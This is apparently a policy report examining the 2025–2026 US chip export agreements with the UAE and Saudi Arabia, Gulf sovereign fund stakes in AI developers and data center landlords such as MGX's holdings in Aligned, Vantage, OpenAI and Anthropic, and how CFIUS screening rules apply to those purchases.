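An AI agreement followed in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit covers the AI memorandum in one sentence, stating that the kingdom gets access to American systems while US technology is protected "from foreign influence". When the reporter Alexandra Kelley asked for more details, the White House said none were available. The next day the two countries' foreign ministers signed a Strategic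 Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The State Department, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), said it covered the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and "expanding high-value investments".

The headline pledges are hard to take literally. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, although its annual economic output is about $540 billion, according to Fortune (2025). By the White House's figures, Emirati direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023, and Saudi direct investment was $9.5 billion. The $600 billion Saudi package also included nearly $142 billion of arms purchases, which are not investments in the ordinary sense. The Emirati promise about data centers is easier to test because it is more specific.

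### What matching a gigawatt would mean

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Emirati deals says the UAE will invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, repeated the commitment in almost the same words on social media, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

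Press reports describe the UAE matching dollars instead of capacity, but they differ on what amount it would match. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE would invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi campus. According to The Star, the UAE would match the value of the chips it received. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi shows why the difference matters.

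A gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, by the Middle East Institute's estimate. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper carrying a wire report, put 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, though prices vary. That comes to some $28,600 per chip, so the chips for one gigawatt would cost:

500,000 × $28,600 ≈ $14.3 billion

The chips are only part of the cost of a data center. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. One gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would then lead to very different obligations in the United States:

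| Basis of the match | Source | What the UAE would owe in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal capacity | White House | A part in data centers totaling 1 gigawatt, which would cost about $38 billion. The size of the part is not stated |
| Equal value of chips | The Star | About $14 billion |
| Equal Emirati spending | Axios | $8 billion to $10 billion, if the estimate that one source gave Axios is right |

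A 1-gigawatt American site would cost $38 billion, so $14 billion would pay for a little over a third of one. But under the official wording, the UAE can merely "invest in" a site rather than pay for all of it. If lenders provided two-thirds of the $38 billion and a Gulf fund bought a fifth of the remaining equity, the fund would spend about $2.5 billion and could say that it had invested in a full gigawatt.

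Matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus with American sites would cost about $190 billion. That is less than 14 percent of the $1.4 trillion pledge, so the UAE could in theory afford to meet the clause even if it paid for everything.

The published clause sets no deadline and does not specify whether investments made before May 2025 count, how to measure "powerful", or what happens if the UAE falls behind. It also treats investing, building and financing as equivalent, although they bring very different rights, so the UAE could meet its commitment with ordinary loans or with control of several large landlords.

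### Months without licenses

For months after the agreement, the Trump administration licensed no Nvidia AI chips for the Emirates. The two explanations that circulated relied mainly on unnamed officials. A *Wall Street Journal* report, summarized in investingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalize their American investments first, and also mentioned national security concerns. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as well as Sacks and some Emirati officials.

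Emirati investment in the United States seems to have mattered a good deal. In early October 2025, The Star reported that BIS had issued the first licenses, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, once the Emiratis had firm plans to invest a matching sum in the United States. The US official who gave this account declined to give a figure for either the chips or the investments. Further licenses would depend partly on how the Emirati investments progressed. The first licenses did not cover any chips for G42.

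Some officials still felt that the security conditions in the May agreement were not detailed enough for chips going to a region with close ties to Beijing. Leaving G42 out of the first batch of chips postponed the decision on the hardest case.

Microsoft had already accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, according to Fortune, and used them to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The dispute in 2025 was about a much larger supply, especially chips that an Emirati company would own.

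### The November approvals

G42 got its first approval on November 19, 2025. The US Commerce Department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Edge Singapore, makes clear that each company could buy that amount, although the statement could be read as giving a combined total.

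At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times what it had been allowed. Still, either company's purchase alone would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's default three-year limit for its whole country, because a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100. To buy that many chips under the rule, G42 or Humain would have had to become a validated end user or rely on its government's assurances to Washington.

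The published conditions are two sentences long. Under the first, the approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements". According to the second, BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance, which suggests that some details were still unsettled on the day of the announcement. The department did not say what the companies must report or how often, who may inspect the buildings, which customers are barred, or what happens after a breach.

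According to a document seen by the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, the administration required assurances from the Saudi government before the kingdom could buy advanced chips. UAE Preferred (2025), a site that promotes Emirati ties with the United States, describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" for the partnership, with audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. That is more detail than the Commerce Department has given, but it comes from an interested party and does not include the actual terms.

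Delivery took about another six months. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. That was about a year after the campus was unveiled. In July 2026, a new American rule made it easier for the UAE government and approved companies to receive chips without a license.

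### The case for the bargain and the case against it

Supporters say the bargain keeps the Gulf on American technology. Sacks argued that it "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that Biden's policy had forced countries there "into China's arms". OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Axios that the aim was to bring as many countries as possible onto "the U.S. rails".

The evidence that Gulf states were about to turn to China is fairly weak. The Star reported that Huawei courted Emirati customers in 2025 but offered only a few thousand older-model chips, plus remote access to better ones in China, and had made little progress by July. Sacks saw Huawei's efforts as a reason to move faster, while other officials in the administration concluded that the company had little to sell. If those officials were right, Washington could have held out for stricter terms without losing the Emirates to a competitor,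 at least for a while.

Critics worry that the technology will reach China anyway. Someone could smuggle chips out of Abu Dhabi, or a Chinese company could rent them remotely through a front company. Having American cloud companies run most of the campus makes both harder. Sacks said that these companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE, which fits the report that G42 would get a fifth. But G42's share would still be 100,000 of the 500,000 chips a year, enough to use 200 megawatts of power, and the security conditions matter most for these chips.

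The other main argument in favor is that the United States needs partners with money and electricity. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, said he did not know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that had capital and ready access to energy and would reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American sites. He has a point about the scale, since a single gigawatt of data center capacity costs tens of billions of dollars and the Gulf funds can supply large sums.

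Some officials and members of Congress questioned building such a large site abroad. If American AI companies come to rely on Abu Dhabi for computing capacity and on Emirati funds for investment, a future administration will find it harder to impose conditions the UAE dislikes. The UAE also depends on the United States, because AI chips age quickly and it will need replacements. That gives Washington recurring leverage, as long as it still requires licenses for the chips.

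Supporters and critics of the approvals both object to the secrecy of the conditions. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute strongly supports the approvals, but he called the November wording a "vague mandate" and asked the Commerce Department to publish its requirements. He thinks clear standards for physical security, cybersecurity and leakage would help companies invest. Publishing the standards would also let outsiders judge whether they were any good. The government might have reasons to withhold some details, such as the layout of a guarded site, but those reasons hardly apply to a list of barred customers or the frequency of inspections.

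Without the terms, it is also hard to tell whether officials traded security for investment. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden, raised a similar concern in March 2026 about a draft rule to extend the approach worldwide. Alper and Nellis reported that the draft would have let Washington ask foreign governments for investment in American data centers, or for security guarantees, before allowing exports of 200,000 chips or more. Khan thought parts of it could reduce smuggling but worried that the administration meant to use licenses as leverage in negotiations with allies. The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach taken in the Gulf, but it withdrew the draft about a week after the report, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

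Investment in the United States is a poor substitute for security guarantees, because a billion dollars spent in Texas does nothing to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi. Private interests were also involved. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the Emiratis used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump, to invest in another crypto company. This does not show that anyone weakened the chip conditions in return, but it makes unpublished terms harder to trust.

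### The American half of the bargain

The published security conditions all concern chips sent abroad. The know-your-customer commitment covers computing power on the Abu Dhabi campus. *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the version of the framework published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies "robust US security standards" to the same campus. BIS's reporting requirements apply to the chips that G42 and Humain buy under their export approvals, and a tracking system G42 is testing for American officials covers chips in the UAE.

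The White House's clause on data centers that the UAE helps to fund in the United States mentions only their size and power. It does not limit the board seats or information a Gulf investor may have, or require the operator to check customers or report large training runs. Unpublished parts of the agreement may include such terms. The UAE's promise to align its national security regulations with American ones might also affect how its funds behave abroad, but nobody has explained how.

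One reason is that export licensing does not cover chips installed in Texas. American officials may also have seen no need for special terms, since the sites and most of their operators are already under US law. But federal law still did not require cloud companies to verify their customers. The Diffusion Rule would not have changed this for American sites, although it would have imposed some checks on Gulf-owned companies in Europe and on renters of European computing power.

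The main safeguard left for the American sites was investment screening by CFIUS. The Commerce Department is a member of that committee, and the commerce secretary was reportedly holding back chips until the Emirati investments were settled. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the administration had also promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries. Officials who wanted the money quickly would therefore help decide whether to attach conditions to it.

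## What Gulf funds bought in 2025 and 2026, and the rights that came with it

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, made most of the known large Gulf purchases in Western AI. By November 2026 it owned stakes in two American data center landlords, a planned campus in France, and the rival AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sizes of most deals are public, but few of the shareholders' agreements are. Those agreements would show who appoints directors and who may see confidential information.

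Some of the money MGX invests comes from outside investors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that its first fund closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion of commitments, $4 billion above its target, and had already invested in 14 companies. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) reports interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Outside investors in such a fund are normally limited partners, so MGX would vote the shares bought with their money, and Abu Dhabi's influence over a company can then be larger than its share of the profits.

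A commitment to a fund is a promise to pay when the manager asks, so MGX has not necessarily spent the $49 billion. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, found that Abu Dhabi's financial center blurred this difference in an official release, which described more than $100 billion of AI-focused capital as deployed in one passage and held in another. MGX's fund made up about half of the total.

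### Stargate and Vantage

MGX's best-known American commitment was to Stargate, its January 2025 venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The four founders planned to spend $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029. According to press reports, OpenAI and SoftBank would each contribute $19 billion for a 40 percent stake, and Oracle and MGX would each contribute $7 billion. These figures can't all be right, because at the price OpenAI and SoftBank were paying, $7 billion would buy nearly 15 percent, and the four stakes would add up to about 109 percent.

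Little of this money seems to have reached the sites under the Stargate name. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the venture had not yet raised any funds toward its $500 billion budget. The Abilene campus went ahead with money from other investors and a bank loan. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more American sites, which brought total planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts. By then "Stargate" had become a label for data centers OpenAI uses, whoever owns them.

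MGX does appear to own part of one such site through a different company, Vantage, which is building the Shackelford campus near Abilene. The Information reported that MGX had acquired a minority stake in Vantage, citing people with knowledge of MGX's data center activities. MGX reportedly also has a seat on Vantage's board. Vantage announced a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts for the Shackelford campus, and it is building another campus of nearly a gigawatt for Oracle and OpenAI in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The price of MGX's stake, its size and any veto rights are not public.

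MGX's stake in any one campus depends on which Vantage company it invested in, because developers often put each campus into a separate company with its own investors and lenders. A shareholder in the parent may own only a small share of a particular campus, but a director of the parent would still normally see the large leases, construction schedules and power contracts for every campus. Oracle owns the chips at Shackelford, so a seat on Vantage's board would not give MGX access to them.

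### The purchase of Aligned

The largest acquisition was of Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company that leases out data centers. In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), and the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) agreed to buy it for about $40 billion from funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie and from other investors. BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX had set up AIP in 2024 to invest in data centers and their power supply, and Nvidia and xAI joined later. MGX was therefore buying into Aligned both directly and through AIP.

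Kuwait has an indirect interest in Aligned through AIP. The Kuwait Investment Authority joined the partnership in 2025 as an anchor investor, one whose large early commitment helps attract others. Singapore's state investor Temasek has the same role. Kuwait is not one of the named buyers, and an anchor investor would normally leave management of the company to the partnership.

The deal closed on July 21, 2026. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX part of $40B Aligned Data Centers acquisition* (2025) listed Aligned at 50 facilities with more than 5 gigawatts. By closing, it had grown to 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). Both sources' figures include planned data centers as well as running ones, and some of the sites are in Brazil, Mexico and Chile.

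The $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes the company's debt, so the buyers' own investment was probably much smaller. AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity to support $100 billion of total investment. If the buyers financed Aligned in the same proportions, they put in about $12 billion of equity, and a one-third stake cost about $4 billion.

They also committed $5 billion of new capital for expansion. A data center without its chips costs very roughly $11 million per megawatt. At that rate, $5 billion would pay for about 450 megawatts, or about 1.4 gigawatts if lenders supplied two-thirds of the total cost. This money is for new capacity, whereas most of the purchase price went to Aligned's previous owners. The Emirati promise to invest in American data centers as large as those in the UAE does not distinguish between building new capacity and buying out existing owners.

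MGX was to become Aligned's largest shareholder, according to a person familiar with the sale who spoke to The Information. If the three named buyers are the only shareholders, MGX would own at least a third of the company, but it would not necessarily have control. BlackRock owns GIP and is the leading partner in AIP, so GIP and AIP could outvote MGX if they acted together and held more than half the shares.

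Invest with Abu Dhabi, the emirate's investment promotion site, says Aligned's chief executive, Andrew Schaap, and his team will stay and the company will keep its "operational independence". This describes the owners' intentions, and owners can usually replace a chief executive. The buyers have not published how many directors each appoints or which decisions each can veto. A shareholder with a third of a private company typically appoints directors and holds vetoes, so MGX probably does, though no public document confirms it.

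Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that AIP and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy Stack Infrastructure's Asia-Pacific data centers, valued at up to $25 billion. Some of those sites are in Australia.

### A French campus and several pledges

In France, MGX is developing a campus with a public co-owner, the state investment bank Bpifrance, and with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The partners presented the project in 2025 with Nvidia's support and a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. According to Varghese, the plan has since grown to as much as 3 gigawatts and gives Mistral priority access.

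Three gigawatts would be more than three and a half times the computing load at Abilene. At Abilene's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, the whole campus would cost about $114 billion, more than twice the size of MGX's fund. The partners will presumably build it in stages and bring in other investors, and the later stages may never happen.

Priority access is a right to use computing power, which owning shares does not provide. It could give Mistral, probably by far the poorest of the three partners, more influence over what happens on the campus than its share of the equity suggests. The partners have not published the terms of this access, including how much of the capacity it covers and who may rent the rest. They also have not said who will operate the chips that other customers use.

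Other announced Gulf projects are further from being built. In January 2025 Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property company DAMAC, appeared beside Trump and pledged at least $20 billion for American data centers, listing states but no specific sites. That May, the White House included a similarly broad $20 billion investment plan from DataVolt in its Saudi package. Both companies are private, so their spending would not make any Gulf state an owner unless a state fund joined them.

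Two smaller investments by state funds are more concrete. In October 2025, Mubadala's asset management arm co-led a $1.38 billion investment in Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site. Abu Dhabi may therefore have an indirect interest in the site's landlord, even though the Stargate venture did not fund the site. Also in 2025, the Qatar Investment Authority formed a data center venture of more than $3 billion with Blue Owl, whose funds are also part of the Abilene landlord. Nothing public suggests that the Qatari money went into Abilene.

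### Shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

MGX has invested in OpenAI since 2024. In October 2025 it took part in a $6.6 billion sale of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In 2026 MGX co-led a $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese.

It also joined a $20 billion funding round at xAI, as did the Qatar Investment Authority. Saudi Arabia's Humain put in $3 billion. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and has since listed on the stock market, so the three investors now own shares in a company that launches rockets, develops AI models and leases computing capacity to others. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and none of the three is known to have a board seat.

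Anthropic was more selective about Gulf money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of them. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. Anthropic later accepted money from the Qatar Investment Authority and from MGX.

The size of a funding round is a poor guide to how much one investor contributed. MGX was among the leaders of Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that MGX was discussing putting in hundreds of millions of dollars. If that was the final amount, MGX provided at most about 3 percent of the round. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May. The announcement published by GIC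 (2026), Singapore's sovereign fund and one of the round's six leaders, listed MGX below the leaders as one of eighteen "significant investors."

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and MGX bought more shares in the offering. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg News that its stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on November 19. The spokesperson's figure allows a rough estimate of MGX's holding, which must have been at least:

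$20 billion ÷ $97.17 ≈ 206 million shares

That is the number of shares MGX would have held if it had paid nothing for them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. MGX therefore owned at least 1.2 percent.

Most of the gain must come from shares that MGX acquired cheaply before 2026. To make $20 billion on shares bought in the February round, MGX would have needed to invest about $6 billion, far more than Bloomberg's sources described. Mubadala's purchase from FTX was cheap and early enough to produce a gain of this size, but it is unclear whether those shares ever passed to MGX. If MGX acquired most of its shares that cheaply, its stake is probably not much above the minimum.

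Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 the next day, which would have cut the gain by at least $1.7 billion. The gain remains unrealized until MGX sells.

### What Anthropic's listing documents disclose

Of the three developers, Anthropic gives the clearest public account of what its shareholders can do. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board through another special share.

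*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that, in practice, the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the general vote fills the other three seats. The founders can decide that vote on their own. Lichtenberg reports a warning in the filing that Class A shareholders' votes will usually not change the result.

The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree how to vote. Their share is then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders would in effect decide. MGX would have a small say, along with every other holder.

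The contracts Anthropic filed include an investors' rights agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Such agreements typically give major investors regular accounts and budgets that the public does not see while a company is private, and end those rights when it lists. After that, US securities rules restrict the company from giving important information to favored shareholders first. If Anthropic's agreement follows the usual pattern, MGX has less of an information advantage over the public than it did a year ago.

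OpenAI is still private, so the same kind of documents are not available. Since its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the directors of the business, so investors have no right to a board seat of their own. They may have contractual rights to information. In Musk's lawsuit against the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated that it had told investors with continuing access to confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. MGX has since invested in both Anthropic and xAI. If MGX ever had such access, it has either lost it, received an exception, or kept it because OpenAI regards those investments as passive.

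The table lists the main holdings, roughly in order of time.

| Investor | Asset | Size | Form of stake | Known governance rights | Who runs the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI, from 2024 | Amount private; co-led a $122 billion round in 2026 | Minority shares | No right to appoint directors; information rights private | Mostly cloud companies |
| MGX | US Stargate venture, January 2025 | Reported $7 billion commitment | Founding shareholder | Not public | Oracle at Abilene, which the venture did not fund |
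| MGX | French campus, 2025 | Up to 3 gigawatts planned | Partner in a joint venture | Not public; Mistral has priority access | Not public |
| MGX | Vantage, reported in 2025 | Not public | Minority shares | Reported board seat | Oracle at Shackelford |
| Mubadala | Crusoe, October 2025 | Co-led a $1.38 billion round | Minority shares | Not public | Oracle at Abilene |
| MGX | Aligned, October 2025 to July 2026 | Company worth about $40 billion | Reportedly the largest shareholder, plus an interest through AIP | Not public | Aligned's tenants |
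| Kuwait Investment Authority | Aligned, through AIP | Not public | Anchor investor in the partnership | Not public | Aligned's tenants |
| MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Humain | xAI, now part of SpaceX, 2026 | Humain $3 billion; others private | Minority shares | None known | SpaceX at its own sites |
| MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, to November 2026 | MGX at least 1.2 percent, by the estimate above | Minority shares | Votes that the founders can outweigh | Mostly cloud companies |

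### How much Western computing capacity is partly Gulf-owned

There is no official count of the frontier-scale capacity in the United States and Europe that has a Gulf state among its owners. Any estimate depends on which owners are counted. Gulf funds also buy listed shares in companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and if these tiny holdings counted, nearly every large American data center would qualify and the estimate would be useless for thinking about oversight.

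The estimate below includes only landlords in which a Gulf state fund has, or reportedly has, a direct stake. It assumes that a third of Aligned's capacity is running, that half of this third serves frontier-scale AI, and that a quarter of the planned capacity at Vantage's two Stargate sites is running. These fractions are guesses because the companies do not publish the actual figures.

| Landlord or site | Running and planned | Estimated frontier-scale capacity now running |
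|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 6.4 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Vantage sites in Shackelford and Port Washington | 2.3 GW | 0.6 GW |
| French campus | 3.0 GW | None |
| Total | 11.7 GW | 1.7 GW |

The first total is somewhat too high for the West because it includes Aligned's Latin American sites. The second could easily be half or double the figure shown. Including Abilene, because Mubadala owns part of Crusoe, would raise it by about 0.8 gigawatts to 2.5. For comparison, the large AI sites Epoch AI was tracking worldwide in November 2026 had a combined computing load of 15.1 gigawatts.

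Gulf states are therefore part-owners of the buildings that house a noticeable minority of today's frontier-scale capacity, and perhaps a larger share of what developers plan to build. Their share of the economic value is smaller. If MGX owned 40 percent of Aligned, for example, its portion of the 1.1 gigawatts there would be about 0.4 gigawatts.

As far as is known, Gulf states own few of the chips in these buildings. The clearest case of chip ownership in the table is SpaceX, which owns and operates AI clusters and has MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Humain as minority shareholders. The estimate excludes SpaceX's sites because these shareholders' stakes are small and Musk controls the company.

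### One owner of rivals and landlords

MGX is unusual in owning parts of both AI developers and data center companies. It has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's parent, and in the company building data centers for OpenAI. It is also reportedly the largest shareholder in another large data center owner, whose tenants could include any developer or cloud company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is the UAE's national security adviser.

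MGX's board does see information about several of these companies together. At its October 2026 meeting, directors reviewed investments in Anthropic and SpaceX and noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing for possible listings, according to Varghese. Any investor with a portfolio of AI companies holds meetings like this, and directors can learn little from revenue figures about how a company trains its models.

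Information from a data center's landlord could reveal more. If OpenAI, through Oracle, asked Vantage to have four more halls ready by a certain month, a Vantage director would learn when OpenAI expects to have a much larger cluster, perhaps a year before the public does. If MGX also received OpenAI's spending plans as a shareholder, it could reasonably guess when the next big training run would start. Anthropic would find that useful, and so might a government that wants to know how fast American AI is advancing.

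No public evidence shows that MGX has used information in this way. Doing so is harder because large tenants usually insist on confidentiality in their leases and directors commonly leave the room when a conflict of interest comes up. A leak would also put MGX's business at risk, since AI companies with many willing investors could shut it out of later funding rounds.

US antitrust law also limits board seats. Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing corporations, and enforcement agencies have argued that it also applies when one investor appoints a different person to each board. Aligned and Vantage both lease data centers to large American customers, so MGX would have to consider this rule if it wanted directors at both, though the companies' legal form might put them outside it.

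#### Influence without votes

An investor may have the most influence over an AI company through money it has not yet invested, because developers often need new capital and few investors can write checks of several billion dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this concern in an internal memo that Wired published in July 2025, before the company took Gulf money on a large scale. He thought the prospect of further investment could give Gulf funds some soft power and make later requests harder to refuse. He proposed seeking purely financial investment and holding firm if the funds asked for more than that.

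Amodei's worry applies less to Anthropic now than it did then. The stock offering and a private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, and Zinner lists seven buyers in the private sale, all technology companies and none from the Gulf. A company that can raise so much elsewhere can disappoint a shareholder with 1 or 2 percent without endangering its funding. OpenAI, which still depends on private investors, may be more exposed.

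Anthropic's suppliers have much more leverage over it than MGX does. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of its stock, almost all of it non-voting, but they also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its cloud partners in the filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." The chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent through notes. According to Rijo, these normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent when issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Unlike a small block of shares, contracts like these affect whether a developer can run its models next year.

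MGX has no known supply contract with any of the three developers, but its sister company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus where OpenAI is the first tenant. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both MGX and G42. If Abu Dhabi wanted something from OpenAI, it could use its role in that campus or the prospect of further investment to bargain. Its existing shares in OpenAI would probably give it less leverage than either.

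#### Incentives of a shared owner

An investor that owns part of every competitor also has less reason than the companies themselves to want fierce competition. If OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic, MGX loses on one holding and gains on another. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that shared ownership by large funds had raised US airline fares by 3 to 7 percent, although later researchers disputed the result.

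In AI, the same incentive could in theory make an investor with stakes in several developers more patient about safety delays, because it would lose less from a pause at one if another gained the business. The incentive could also lead the investor to oppose a limit on computing power that applied to everyone, since that would hurt all of its developers at once and leave its data centers with fewer tenants. Both effects are speculative when stakes are as small as the one estimated for Anthropic.

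Aligned is the only investment in which MGX's stake is probably large enough to influence decisions. If MGX has directors on Aligned's board, they could help decide which sites to expand, which tenants to offer new halls, and whether to sell the company. They could favor an AI developer in which MGX has invested, but the other owners would lose money if a better-paying tenant went elsewhere, and BlackRock must also answer to its own clients. In buildings already leased, the tenant's contract would mostly determine who may use the space until the lease expires.

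## How investment screening treated the purchases in 2025 and 2026

CFIUS can review a Gulf fund's purchase only if the deal fits a category in its regulations, which Treasury wrote before the boom in AI data centers. Under those rules, a state fund that buys a large stake in a data center landlord may well need clearance, but a foreign company that builds its own data center in the United States and installs chips there often does not.

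The treasury secretary chairs the committee, which can clear a deal, negotiate conditions, or refer the case to the president. Only the president can prohibit a deal.

### What CFIUS can review

The main rules are Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which Treasury issued in January 2020. They give CFIUS two main grounds for reviewing an investment in a company.

One is control, which does not require a majority. An investor has control if it has the power to decide important matters, whether or not it ever uses that power. Those matters include selling or leasing the company's principal assets, approving its budget, entering or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers. The rules give examples with surprisingly small stakes:

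- A fund with 7 percent of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts.
- An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other important decisions.
- An investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not have control. Those protections include a veto over selling the whole company.

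A data center landlord earns its revenue by leasing out its principal assets, so an investor that can veto large leases probably has control, even with a small stake.

The other ground, which Congress added in 2018, is a non-controlling investment of any size in a sensitive business. The business must deal in critical technology, listed infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of three things: non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in certain decisions beyond voting its shares. In one of the examples, an investor buys 4 percent of a company that runs a terminal at a strategic seaport and gains the right to approve the terminal's customers. CFIUS can review that investment. If AI data centers had the same status as strategic ports, a right to approve tenants would presumably count too.

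### Ordinary AI data centers are not on the infrastructure list

They do not have that status, at least in the list as issued in 2020. The list covers refineries above a certain output, large water systems, stock exchanges and much else, but the only data centers it includes are those located where a submarine cable comes ashore. It sets no threshold for computing power.

Some AI campuses may qualify because of their electrical equipment. The list includes power plants that form part of the main grid and storage connected to it, so a landlord that owns a large grid battery could count as a sensitive business. Whether Abilene's own power plant counts would depend on its role in the grid.

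The critical technology criterion is also hard to apply to a data center's landlord, because the business must produce, design, test, manufacture or develop the technology, and a landlord only houses it. A cloud company that buys and installs Nvidia's chips is probably in much the same position, unless it also designs its own chips.

The data category covers companies that hold identifiable information, such as health or financial records, on more than a million people. Morgan Lewis thinks data centers may fall under CFIUS if they host sensitive personal data or serve government customers. That argument is stronger for a cloud company than for a landlord with no access to its tenants' computers, and stronger still for an AI developer, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts.

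AI developers may also qualify as producers of critical technology. The 2025 Diffusion Rule added the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled exports. The rule is still legally in effect, though unenforced, so a lawyer could argue that a developer above this threshold makes a controlled technology. This is the only way the size of a training run might affect CFIUS's jurisdiction, and it would apply to investments in the developer, not in the data center.

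### When a state-linked investor must file

Most filings are voluntary. Companies make them because clearance normally protects a deal from being reopened, whereas the government can still review and undo an unfiled deal years later. In 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020. CFIUS also looks for unreported deals, and in 2025 it identified thousands, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

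An investor with state backing must file at least 30 days before completing a deal if both of these are true:

- it is acquiring 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business, and
- a single foreign state holds 49 percent or more of the votes in the investor.

The second test adds national and regional governments together, so Abu Dhabi's holdings count with those of the UAE. For indirect holdings, the rules treat a stake of half or more in a company as if it were the whole. Suppose a state owns 75 percent of company B, which owns 51 percent of investor A. The state's interest in A is then:

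75% × 100% = 75%

If B owns 49 percent of A instead, the calculation becomes:

75% × 49% = 36.75%

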